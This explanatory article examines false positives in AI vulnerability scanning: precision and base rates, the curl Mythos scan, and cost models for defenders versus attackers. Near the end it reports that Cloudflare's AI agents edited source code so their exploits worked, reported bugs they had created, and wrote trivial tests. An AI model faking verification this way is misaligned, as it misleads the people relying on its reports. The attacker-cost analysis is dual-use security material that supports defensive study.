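# False positives in AI vulnerability finding and their unequal cost to defenders and attackers

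## Vulnerability findings and the ways they can be wrong

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to break its security, for example to read another person's files or run code on their computer. Researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and running automatic tools on it. AI systems now do a large share of this searching. A language model can process a whole program and describe possible flaws in fluent prose.

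A suspected vulnerability is only a candidate finding until somebody checks it. The flaw may not exist, or it may exist but not matter. Strictly, a false positive is a finding that reports a vulnerability where there is none, but people in software security use the term for several kinds of mistake, so two accounts of the same scan can give different counts of false positives.

### From candidate finding to fix or exploit

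A finder may be an independent researcher hoping for a bug bounty (a payment from a company or project for a valid report), an employee scanning the company's own code, a volunteer, or an attacker. All of them can run the same AI tool on the same code and get the same candidate findings, but they differ in what they do next.

A finder who wants the flaw fixed reports it. In an open-source project, the report goes to a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and releases its fixes. In a company, it goes to the security team. The receiver then has to triage the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether to fix it.

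The curl project makes a widely used tool and code library for transferring data over networks. Under its vulnerability disclosure policy, a reporter files the finding on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, and a member of the security team replies so that the reporter knows a human has seen it. The team investigates, accepts or rejects the claim, and explains any rejection. Developers fix flaws of low or medium severity in public. They fix high and critical ones in a private copy of the code, which they merge at most 48 hours before the release. The project then publishes an advisory with a CVE number, an identifier from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *The life of a curl security bug* (2017), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how the team assesses a report. The team first considers whether the reported behaviour is a bug, something the documentation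 already describes, or misuse, and only then whether anyone could abuse it.

After a fix ships, everyone who runs the software still has to install it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Organisations that run the software also do their own triage. According to Ulrich Lang (2026), in *attackers need one vulnerability*, they need to know whether anyone can reach the affected code, whether their own build and configuration include it, and whether some other control already blocks the attack. (Lang's company sells a tool that helps answer these questions.) A real flaw in curl can therefore be irrelevant to a company that never switches on the affected feature.

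An attacker exploits weaknesses instead of reporting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates discovery, which means finding a weakness, from exploit development, which means creating code or input that uses a known weakness to make software do something it should not. An attack needs both, and it must also get past the target's other defenses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds this last condition to the common remark that attackers need to succeed only once.

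### Counting errors

Take a scanner that goes through a program one function at a time (a function is a named block of code that does one job) and either flags the function as vulnerable or passes it. When it flags a vulnerable function, the result is a true positive (TP). When it flags a sound one, the result is a false positive (FP). A vulnerable function that it passes is a false negative (FN), and a sound function that it passes is a true negative (TN). Three ratios follow:

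precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Recall is the share of the program's vulnerabilities that the scanner reports. The false positive rate is the share of sound functions that the scanner wrongly flags. It differs from the complement of precision because it divides by the number of sound functions rather than the number of flags, and most programs have far more sound functions than flags.

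The industry does not keep false positive rate, precision and recall apart. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* gives a false positive rate of about 30% for the security company Palo Alto Networks, which had scanned its products with several AI models. This almost certainly means that about 30% of the findings were wrong, which is a precision of about 70%. In the statistical sense, a 30% false positive rate would mean that the models flagged nearly a third of the company's sound code. Lang reports a "true-positive rate" of 90.8% for Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, because outside reviewers judged 1,726 of 1,900 findings valid. This figure is also a precision, whereas in statistics the true positive rate is another name for recall. The recall of these scans is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in those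 projects.

### The base rate

A scanner's precision, the share of its findings that are real vulnerabilities, depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common vulnerabilities are in the code it examines. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the vulnerable functions and about 100 of the 9,990 sound ones, so its precision is 9 out of about 109, or about 8%.

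The scanner in this example gives the right verdict on 99% of all functions, and yet eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. (A scanner that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.) In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

When vulnerabilities are rare, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Changing one number at a time in the example shows which of them matter:

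| Vulnerable functions in 10,000 | Recall | False positive rate | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |

Perfect recall raises precision by one percentage point, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate raises it from 8% to 47%. The last row represents a well-kept project. As its maintainers fix the vulnerabilities they find, the base rate drops, and so does the precision of an unchanged scanner.

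Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, brought this argument into computer security with *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy.

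Axelsson studied intrusion detection, in which software watches a network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are signs of a real attack. Even if the detector caught all of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He assumed these inputs and called for measurements to replace them, but even with considerably different inputs, the false alarm rate limits what such a system can do much more than the detection rate does.

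He also believed that a low share of genuine alarms would soon "teach" a security officer to ignore all of them, even if the officer had time to check each one. Engineers at Google later defined an effective false positive as any warning its receiver chooses not to act on, whether or not the warning is technically correct.

The analogy with code is imperfect. A network produces a million new log records every day, but once somebody clears a function, it stays cleared until the code around it changes. A language model searching for vulnerabilities also usually reports only the problems it suspects, without giving a verdict on every function. One report may cover a single line or an interaction between five files. Without a count of true negatives, people who run AI scans can't compute a false positive rate, so they mostly report precision, which depends heavily on what they count as a real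 finding.

### Kinds of wrong finding

Axelsson admitted that treating detection as a yes-or-no matter was a simplification. It is also a simplification for vulnerability findings, which can be wrong in at least five ways.

The simplest kind of false positive is an invented flaw, where the code does not behave as the finding claims. Usually the finder has missed a safeguard elsewhere in the code. During an AI scan of curl in May 2026, the model flagged a comparison that might fail on a missing value, then read the comparison function and found that it handles missing values. The scan's log, *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*, lists the comparison among its dismissed candidates. If the model had not read that function, it could have reported the comparison to the maintainers as a vulnerability.

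A harmless bug is a real programming error that has no meaningful effect on security. curl's policy lists many examples. A small memory leak does not count as a vulnerability, because long-running programs need to cope with growing memory use anyway. Most crashes that a malicious server can trigger do not count either, since such a server can already do similar damage by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data. Andrew Nesbitt (2026), in *not a security issue*, would add to such lists mismatches between documentation and behaviour, which AI scanners flag constantly. These mismatches are technically defects but often not security problems.

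An otherwise dangerous flaw may be unreachable, meaning that no input controlled by an outsider can get to the flawed code. Sometimes reachability can be determined from the program alone, as when an earlier step rejects every dangerous value, but often it depends on what one assumes about the attacker. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by a developer who receives such reports, describes AI-written ones that assume a break-in has already happened and then present normal behaviour as the flaw. In one, a web application would leak a sensitive system file if its public folder already contained a link to that file. The report does not explain how an attacker would put the link there.

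For this reason Nesbitt recommends that projects publish a short threat model that states who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the project tries to protect. He thinks three or four paragraphs are enough for most projects, and he expects most maintainers to write the list of exclusions first, as bad reports come in, and the reasoning later. Without a threat model, a finder and a maintainer can agree on what the code does and still disagree on whether it has a vulnerability. Research datasets have the same problem. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, collections of labelled code snippets contain wrong labels partly because some snippets are vulnerable only under conditions that the snippet does not show.

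A duplicate is a correct finding that somebody has already reported. It counts as a true positive in precision calculations, but the maintainer learns nothing new from it. AI has made duplicates common because many people run similar models over the same code. *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), from the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, is a first-hand account of triaging 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and describes three to five duplicates as usual. The same newsletter quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, arguing that bugs found with AI hardly count as secret and that reporters could at least see each other's reports if they sent them to a public list instead of a private one.

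Last, a finding can describe a real flaw but have the wrong severity rating. curl uses four severity levels, ranging from low, for problems that are very hard or unlikely to trigger, to critical, for those that let a remote attacker easily take over a system in a common configuration. The project refuses to use CVSS, the standard formula for scoring severity. Stenberg has objected that CVSS tends to give any network product a high score and doesn't account for the chance that only a few people use the affected feature. AI models can also overstate severity. According to Axios, the testing company XBOW found in internal tests that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings.

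### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

The best example of how much these distinctions matter also comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, judged it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. curl was supposed to get access through the Linux Foundation, but Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the access never arrived. Instead, someone who already had the model ran it on curl's code and sent him the report on 6 May.

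The project was a hard target, and the reasoning about base rates suggests that precision would be low. It had about 176,000 lines of code and had been through years of automated testing, and other AI tools had led to two to three hundred bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The scan followed a strict procedure. The verification standard in its log has "no false positives" in the heading, and a candidate had to meet five conditions to count as a finding: the dangerous value came from outside, no earlier check blocked it, the data type did not rule out the problem, the code was reachable in a normal build, and the consequence was concrete.

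Five findings were reported as confirmed security vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues on curl's security team spent some hours reviewing them and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. They judged three to be false positives because they described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation for programmers. They considered the fifth "just a bug".

Other accounts give different numbers. Epoch AI reports one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, while Axios reports one low-severity bug, several false positives and one issue that curl considered insignificant. Stenberg's first-hand post gives the correct count of three false positives and one harmless bug. Epoch AI evidently counted the bug as a fourth false positive.

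Precision depends on what counts as a correct finding. It was one in five if only vulnerabilities count, and two in five if genuine programming errors count too. Stenberg objected to the three false positives because the documentation already covered the shortcomings they described, which implies that the shortcomings exist. The list may therefore have described the code's behavior correctly in all five cases. The total could also be counted as four, because the second finding appears in the log as an addendum to the fourth, with a recommendation to file the two together.

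The log also shows that a finding can pass a demanding check and still fail triage. The vulnerability that survived triage is almost certainly the third on the list. curl's advisory *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026) describes the same flaw, in which curl could reuse a connection whose encryption settings did not match the new request, and credits Nesbitt, "powered by Mythos". The model had confirmed that finding only by reading the code. It had reproduced the first and fourth by running test programs, but the curl team rejected both as vulnerabilities. A successful test shows that the software behaves as the finding describes, but not whether that behaviour breaks a promise made to users. None of the five conditions in the verification standard covered that question, although it comes first in the order of questions Stenberg gave in 2017. The model did consider it in places, as when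 it moved one candidate out of the security findings, partly because the application controls the setting, and suggested a note in the documentation instead.

Its severity ratings also tended to be too high. The log lists the third finding as between low and medium, but curl rated it low. The fourth and fifth findings, the only ones rated simply medium, turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

The same report was much more accurate about bugs in general. Besides the five, it described bugs that the model had classed as not being vulnerabilities. Stenberg put the total at about twenty, very well explained, with "barely any false positives". The scan's list of bugs was nearly all correct, but its list of vulnerabilities was mostly wrong, and people have cited it as evidence both that false positives are common and that they are rare. One Epoch AI article does both, counting four false positives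 in curl and later noting that curl's maintainers saw few. The case is small, and curl is far from typical. Its maintainers have documented what they consider a vulnerability in unusual detail, and they had stopped paying for reports in January 2026, after the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%.

### The claim about unequal costs

Many writers on AI and security hold that wrong findings hurt defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to evaluate every credible finding, then fix each real vulnerability or knowingly accept the risk. AI makes this harder. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a model can write a plausible but wrong report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. An attacker can try a thousand leads, drop the ones that fail and keep going until one works. The failures take computing time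 and effort, and carry some risk of alerting the target. In Lang's words, "Attackers and defenders do not need the same accuracy." If that is right, the same tool with the same error rate helps an attacker more than it helps a defender.

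## What a wrong finding costs each side

The idea that attackers can tolerate more mistakes than defenders is older than AI scanning. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson described a hypothetical product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy, an attacker with a thousand hours a year, finds one bug in a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has ten million hours of testing. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs a year and have a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. His inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his argument. Brian would also report so many bugs that the vendor would start ignoring him.

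Brian, the defender, reports no wrong findings, but he loses because he misses the bug that Paddy, the attacker, found. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* similarly sums up the argument that finding one bug is easier than finding all of them.

Newer versions of the argument concern AI and also consider wrong findings. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because attackers tolerate errors better. The essay *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* describes an attacker who asks a model for twenty options, discards nineteen and lightly edits the best one. The essayist still expects defenders to catch up, because they own the systems and can compare a model's suggestions with what happens on them.

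The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives the argument a formula. An attacker can take any of several paths to a target, and each path runs through several layers of defence. If *b* is the chance of getting past a given layer,

P(breach) = 1 − ∏(paths) [1 − ∏(layers) *b*]

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three defensive layers, a single path works 0.1% of the time, but a hundred such paths give a 9.5% chance that at least one works. The Alliance, an industry group, says these numbers are illustrative and that real paths are not independent. Its formula does not account for wrong findings. The Alliance also assumes that attackers need almost no effort to choose where to look, though it acknowledges that effective targeting requires some validation.

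These accounts mostly assume that defenders need people's time to check findings, while attackers can check theirs with almost no effort. They also tend to assume that one flaw is enough for an attack, that defenders can't limit how many findings they receive, and that the two sides find different flaws. A small calculation shows how much each assumption contributes to the imbalance.

### The price of one real finding

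Suppose one check costs *c* dollars and a share *p* of the candidate findings is real. Someone working through them makes 1/*p* checks on average for each real one, so

cost of one real finding = *c* / *p*

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* estimates *c* at $36, for half an hour of a security engineer's time. At a precision of 10%, each real finding costs $360 in engineer time.

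Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use a fuller version that adds the cost of generating the candidates to the cost of checking them, then divides by the number of real findings. Their example is a search of the Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities, or one for every 5.1 reports. If experts costing $100 to $250 an hour had spent half an hour to two hours on each report, checking would have cost $5,600 to $56,000 in total, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues assumed these hours and rates to see whether checking could cost as much as running the AI.

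The same formula applies to attackers, so low precision makes real findings more expensive for both sides. An attacker's precision is lower, because a flaw must be exploitable as well as real to be useful in an attack.

### Stopping at the first success

A scan might produce 200 candidate findings. If 20 are real vulnerabilities and five of those are exploitable, the defender checks all 200 and fixes the 20.

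The attacker checks the same candidates in random order and stops at the first exploitable one. The five exploitable findings cut the other 195 into six stretches: one before the first, four in between and one after the last. On average the stretches are equally long, at 32.5 findings each. The attacker therefore expects to go through 32.5 useless candidates and then hit an exploitable one, which makes 33.5 checks. With *N* candidates, *K* of them exploitable, the formula is

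expected checks to the first success = (*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1)

which here is 201/6.

The defender makes six times as many checks as the attacker because the defender has to find all five exploitable flaws, while the attacker needs only one. The number of checks per exploitable flaw is almost the same, at 40 for the defender and about 34 for the attacker.

False positives don't change this ratio much, because they multiply both sides' costs by about the same factor. If a worse scanner returned 400 candidates with the same five exploitable flaws among them, the defender would make 400 checks and the attacker about 67, still a ratio of six. If a perfect scanner returned only the 20 real flaws, the defender would make 20 checks and the attacker 3.5, a ratio of nearly six. In dollars, the defender's cost grows more because it was larger to begin with. Ulrich Lang makes the related point that perfect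 accuracy would still leave defenders with ten thousand real findings to deal with.

The defender makes roughly *K* + 1 times as many checks as the attacker, where *K* is the number of exploitable flaws. If only one of the 200 candidates is exploitable, the attacker needs about 100 checks on average, half as many as the defender. If none is, the attacker makes all 200 checks and finds nothing to exploit.

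The advantage also shrinks when an attack needs more than one flaw, as attacks on well-defended software often do. Reaching the second exploitable finding takes 67 checks on average, the third about 100 and the fifth about 168. In an experiment that Pesoli and colleagues cite, Claude made several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and produced two crude Firefox exploits. Both worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's security features, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

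Attackers working separately don't benefit from each other's checks unless they trade information. Six of them checking the list make 201 checks in total, about as many as one defender makes, and that defender's fixes shut out all six.

### What a check costs

Estimates of how long a human check takes vary widely. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent need about ten minutes to check one warning from its static analysis tool, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report to curl takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. In the Tencent study, AI models also judged the warnings, and they were faster and far cheaper.

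| Who checks | Time per check | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|
| AI model at Tencent | 2 to 110 seconds | $0.001 to $0.12 |
| Reviewer at Tencent, one look | 10 minutes | $12 at Contrast Security's rate of $72 an hour |
| Engineer, as assumed by Contrast Security | 30 minutes | $36 |
| Expert, as assumed by Pesoli and colleagues | 30 minutes to 2 hours | $50 to $500 |

The AI models were not equally good at it. The combination that kept the most real bugs among the two methods joining AI with static analysis, one called LLM4PFA running on Claude Opus 4, removed 94% of the false alarms and kept 88% of the real bugs. Applied to the 200 candidates, a filter like that would leave about 28 for a person to look at. An attacker could use the same filter and would then reach the first exploitable flaw after five or six human checks. (Tencent's warnings covered only three types of bug, so the rates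 might not carry over to AI findings.)

| Method of checking the 200 candidates | Defender pays | Attacker pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use a person at $36 a check | $7,200 | about $1,200 | about $6,000 |
| Both use the AI filter, then a person | about $1,050 | about $200 | about $850 |
| Both use an AI model alone at $0.12 a check | $24 | $4 | $20 |
| Defender uses a person, attacker an AI model | $7,200 | $4 | about $7,200 |

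When both sides have the same automatic checker, the defender still pays five or six times as much as the attacker, but the difference in dollars nearly disappears. The remaining costs are fixing 20 flaws for the defender and building an attack for the attacker.

The last row shows the case proponents usually describe, in which the defender's cost is 1,800 times the attacker's. A factor of six comes from the attacker stopping early, and the remaining factor of 300 comes from the difference in cost per check. How realistic this is depends on whether an attacker can automate a check that a defender can't. This is plausible, because an attacker only needs to know that an exploit works, while a maintainer also has to decide, as curl's team did, whether the behaviour breaks a promise to users.

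Even automatic checks use up an attacker's budget, though. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, recorded 300 runs in which an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and run programs) searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Verifying a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as forming the suspicion, and verification took 73.8% of the budget. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions, started to verify 24 and abandoned 63% of those attempts. When the researchers planted harmless code that looked vulnerable, agents on the same budget found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities. Wrong leads therefore reduce the number of real vulnerabilities a machine attacker finds. Even at a few cents per check, an attacker with a fixed budget has to decide which candidates to skip.

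A defender can lose more by acting on a wrong finding than by checking it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of CrowdStrike's 2024 update to its security product, which grounded airlines. If a team lets AI fix whatever AI has flagged, some of the fixes will change code that was fine and may break it. An attacker who tries an exploit against a function that isn't vulnerable usually moves on.

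### What a miss costs

At Tencent, a developer looks at every warning, and the company pays for a second person to look again at those the developer calls false, so that real bugs aren't dismissed. With one look for each of the 20 real bugs and two for each of the 180 false alarms, a defender would need 380 looks in the example of 200 candidates. The attacker would still need about 34, having little reason to look again at a lead that seems dead. The ratio rises from six to eleven, and here false positives do cause the increase, because a defender has to be sure before dismissing a warning. This is probably the best support the calculation gives to the claim that false positives hurt defenders more.

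An attacker who drops a good lead by mistake loses one of several options. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers choose the easiest reliable way in, which is often a stolen password. In the 2025 Verizon data they cite, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 22%.

Misses matter most when a flaw that the defender missed is one that the attacker has found. Suppose the defender has an 80% chance of finding and fixing each of the five exploitable flaws, and the attacker independently has a 50% chance of finding each. A given flaw is then both open and known to the attacker with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The chance that none of the five is in this state is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the attacker has at least one usable flaw in 41% of cases. In general, if the defender fixes a share *d* and the attacker finds a share *a*,

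P(attacker has a usable flaw) = 1 − [1 − (1 − *d*)·*a*]^*K*

Raising the defender's share from 80% to 90% lowers the attacker's chance to 23%. Getting it down to 5% takes a share of 98%.

False positives do not appear in this formula, but they affect *d* by using up the defender's time. A defender who has time to check only 100 of the 200 candidates fixes about half of the exploitable flaws, and the attacker's chance rises to 76%. Tencent's AI filter, which discards 12% of the real bugs, would leave the attacker with a chance of about 27%. A defender who would otherwise run out of time is much better off with the filter, but one with enough people to check every candidate by hand should worry about the real bugs it discards.

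The calculation also assumes that a fix closes the flaw for good. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that attacked and repaired the same software. In 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), a different exploit still worked after the defender had stopped the original one. Some of these intervals captured unfinished repairs, and they weren't independent, so the 18% is not a failure rate for finished fixes. If finished fixes did fail that often, and the attacker found the way around them as easily as any other flaw, the attacker's chance in the example would rise from 41% to about 61%.

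### When both sides find the same flaws

The figure of 41% assumes that the attacker's findings are independent of the defender's. Anderson relied on the same thing when he wrote that "different testers find different bugs". Two sides running similar AI models may not be different testers. What matters is the chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender has missed:

| Attacker's chance of finding a flaw that the defender missed | Attacker has at least one usable flaw |
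|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 50% (independent findings) | 41% |
| 100% | 67% |

At the top of the table, the attacker knows only flaws that the defender has already fixed. At the bottom, the attacker finds everything the defender misses, perhaps by searching in a completely different way.

There is some evidence that AI models tend to find and miss the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran ten small, cheap models four times each on code containing 95 known vulnerabilities. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11. If each model had found flaws independently at its observed rate, the expected number in each group would have been less than one. The overlap was far from complete, however. The best model missed 30 flaws in its four runs, and the other nine together found 19 of those. An attacker with all nine would have had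 plenty of flaws to choose from, but would have needed nine times as many runs.

This test probably exaggerates the overlap between a real attacker and a real defender. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability analysis, and its own AI system had discovered all 95 flaws. The models also knew which files to look in. The test includes no flaws that only a skilled person would notice.

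*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) covers a different type of flaw, mistakes in an application's business logic, such as who is allowed to approve what. Six AI systems together solved 63 of 132 cases, including 43 that at least two systems solved. Even two runs of the same model overlapped only partly in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), sharing between 35% and 83% of the confirmed vulnerabilities that either run found. An attacker using the same model as the defender could therefore expect to find a few flaws that the defender's run had missed. The defender could reduce this risk by running the model again.

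Overlap looks much smaller in raw output. Contrast Security ran three scanners on one application, and they agreed on only 3 of 59 findings. One scanner, run three times, repeated 6 of about 35. These lists include false positives, which may rarely repeat. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Douglas Bagnall, who works on the widely used file-sharing program Samba, estimates that people report perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once. So far, he thinks, the invalid reports are each invalid in a different way. If that is generally true, real flaws overlap more than the raw lists do, and a finding that turns up in two independent scans is more likely to be real. A finding that doesn't turn up again can still be real. Contrast Security's two clearest real vulnerabilities came from two of the scanners, and the third missed both.

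When defenders and attackers find the same flaws, defenders benefit only once users have installed the fix. Until then the overlap makes things worse, because an attacker with a similar model may already know about the flaw. Clemens Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reports that independent groups using language models submit the same flaw during the embargo, when finders and maintainers keep it secret while they prepare a fix. This fits Linus Torvalds's argument that bugs found with AI hardly count as secret. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) also emphasises this delay, noting that organisations can now discover flaws at machine speed but many still take weeks or months to fix them.

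### Who decides how many findings to check

A company that scans its own code can decide how many candidates to look at. A sensible rule is to check a finding only if

chance that it is real × benefit if it is real > cost of checking

For a defender, a real finding is worth the damage avoided minus the cost of the fix. If that value is $1,000 and a check costs $36, findings are worth checking as long as more than 3.6% of them are real. With an AI check at $0.12, one real finding in 8,000 would be enough. An attacker can apply the same rule but has to count only exploitable flaws. In the example, 10% of the candidates are real and 2.5% are exploitable. At $36 a check, checking them makes sense only if each real flaw is worth at least $360 to the defender, or each exploitable flaw at least $1,440 to the attacker.

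The rule also applies to reporting a finding to somebody else, but then the reporter decides whether to send it and the maintainer bears most of the cost. Suppose 1% of a scanner's findings are real and a project pays a $500 bounty. Each report earns the reporter $5 on average and costs a few cents to produce, so a reporter who cares only about the money will send all of them. The maintainer spends $36 of time on each report for an average benefit of $10. A report is worth sending only if it meets the rule with the maintainer's time included, and the easiest way for a reporter to ensure that is to check the finding first.

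The defender's burden can keep growing as more outsiders submit unchecked findings. Suppose five outsiders each run a scanner on the same project and forward all 200 candidates. If the five scans find the same real bugs but different false ones, as Bagnall's experience suggests they might, the maintainers can drop 80 duplicates and have 920 candidates left to check, at a cost of about $33,000. An attacker with one of the five lists still needs only 34 checks, or $1,200. The defender's cost has risen from 6 to 27 times the attacker's, mostly because of other people's wrong findings. This increase does not apply to a company's security team that runs only its own scan.

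### The $315 scan

The best-known figure for the cost of wrong findings comes from Contrast Security, which sells software that monitors applications while they run. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan an enterprise application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. At 30 minutes each and $72 an hour, checking all 3,560 would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. Stenberg quoted the figure in an October 2026 presentation. The company's article ends by recommending runtime visibility, which it sells, so it had an interest in making source code scans look expensive.

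The multiplication is correct, but the $128,000 is a projection rather than money anyone spent. It assumes an engineer would spend half an hour on every finding, although many weren't worth that time, according to the article. At Tencent's ten minutes per finding, the total would be $43,000. It would be $1.8 million using the highest estimate from Pesoli and colleagues, and $427 using an AI check at $0.12 per finding.

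The article also gives no precision for this scan, so we can't tell from the total whether the scan was a bad deal. By the formula, each real vulnerability would cost about $360 if 10% of the findings were real and $3,600 if 1% were. The article's only hint about precision comes from another test, in which a panel of three AI models reviewed 523 findings and confirmed 14.9% of them, about 78. Human engineers judged half of those to be wrong, which leaves about 39 real ones, or about 7.5% of the findings. The true share may be higher, because the panel couldn't decide on 57% of the findings. If the big scan had the same precision, each real flaw would cost at most about $480, which many companies would gladly pay for a serious one.

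Contrast Security makes a similar omission when it compares the cheap scan with one that used specialised agents. The second scan produced more reliable findings, including a real flaw that let users gain extra privileges. The company estimated that a full scan of this kind would cost $65,000 to $150,000 including triage, about the same as the cheap one, and concluded that smarter AI had only moved the costs around. But the article doesn't give the number or importance of the real vulnerabilities each scan would find, so readers can't tell whether the two are equally good value.

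The figure also describes only the defender's side. An attacker who got the list of 3,560 findings, five of them exploitable flaws, would need about 594 checks to reach the first. At the same rate, those checks would cost $21,000 and take nearly 300 hours. An attacker would also need the application's source code to run the scan that produces the list, and companies usually keep that code private.

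## How a candidate finding is checked

A reviewer, human or AI, can read the code and judge whether a finding is right, or somebody can run the software and see whether it misbehaves as predicted. These two checks can catch different errors even when they take the same effort. Running the software usually gives stronger evidence, but it requires a working copy and suits some kinds of flaw better than others.

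### Running a proof of concept

A proof of concept is a small program or input that triggers a suspected flaw. The tester runs it and watches for a crash or another sign of the flaw. This works well for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. These errors don't always cause a crash, so testers often switch on extra checks that stop the program at the first illegal access. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes an example from the company's AI scans of its own code. An agent compiled a thirty-line loop that parses messages, ran it with memory protection on, and showed that the loop was reading from the wrong part of memory.

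Most invented flaws fail when someone runs a proof of concept. If the finder overlooked a safeguard, the safeguard stops the input and nothing happens. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from a security institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, argues that AI tools that must supply a working proof of concept can do little harm, because their false positives never trigger anything and the flaws they miss leave defenders no worse off than before. The point about missed flaws holds only if a clean scan doesn't lead anyone to look less carefully.

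*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for flaws in seven targets, run by one person with teams of AI agents. More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed that it had a "padding oracle", a flaw in which a program's responses to tampered messages reveal enough to decrypt them. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key gave identical results, so an attacker would have learned nothing. The earlier agents had all wrongly assumed that a correctly padded message always yields the real key.

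A proof of concept can also succeed for the wrong reason. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code so that their exploit worked, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that proved something trivial, such as that a function designed to run commands can run them. In Agarwal's search, a test meant to detect a leak in another encryption library, wolfSSL, detected a value that the test itself had computed. Cloudflare now requires the proof of concept to run against the unmodified code, and treats a finding without a working proof of concept as fake.

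This rule removes many false positives, but it also discards real flaws that are hard to reproduce. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) uses a less strict rule. Its system runs a test in isolation when feasible and records whether the test reaches the suspected code, which helps rule out a crash somewhere else. If no test is feasible, the report lists the conditions that remain unproven.

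### Comparing the code with and without a fix

A test can fail because of a mistake in the test or an unrelated bug. To check, a tester can run the same test on two versions of the program that differ only in the fix. If the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, the code that the fix changed caused the failure.

For a known vulnerability, the patched version already exists, and some AI evaluations score findings by comparing it with the vulnerable version. For a new finding, somebody has to write the fix first. Cloudflare requires its agents to propose a patch with every confirmed finding. Its system runs the test before and after applying the patch, and blocks the change if the test still fails or if the patch breaks other tests. A human has to approve every fix, because when Cloudflare earlier let a model write its own patches, a few repaired the original bug but broke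 something else.

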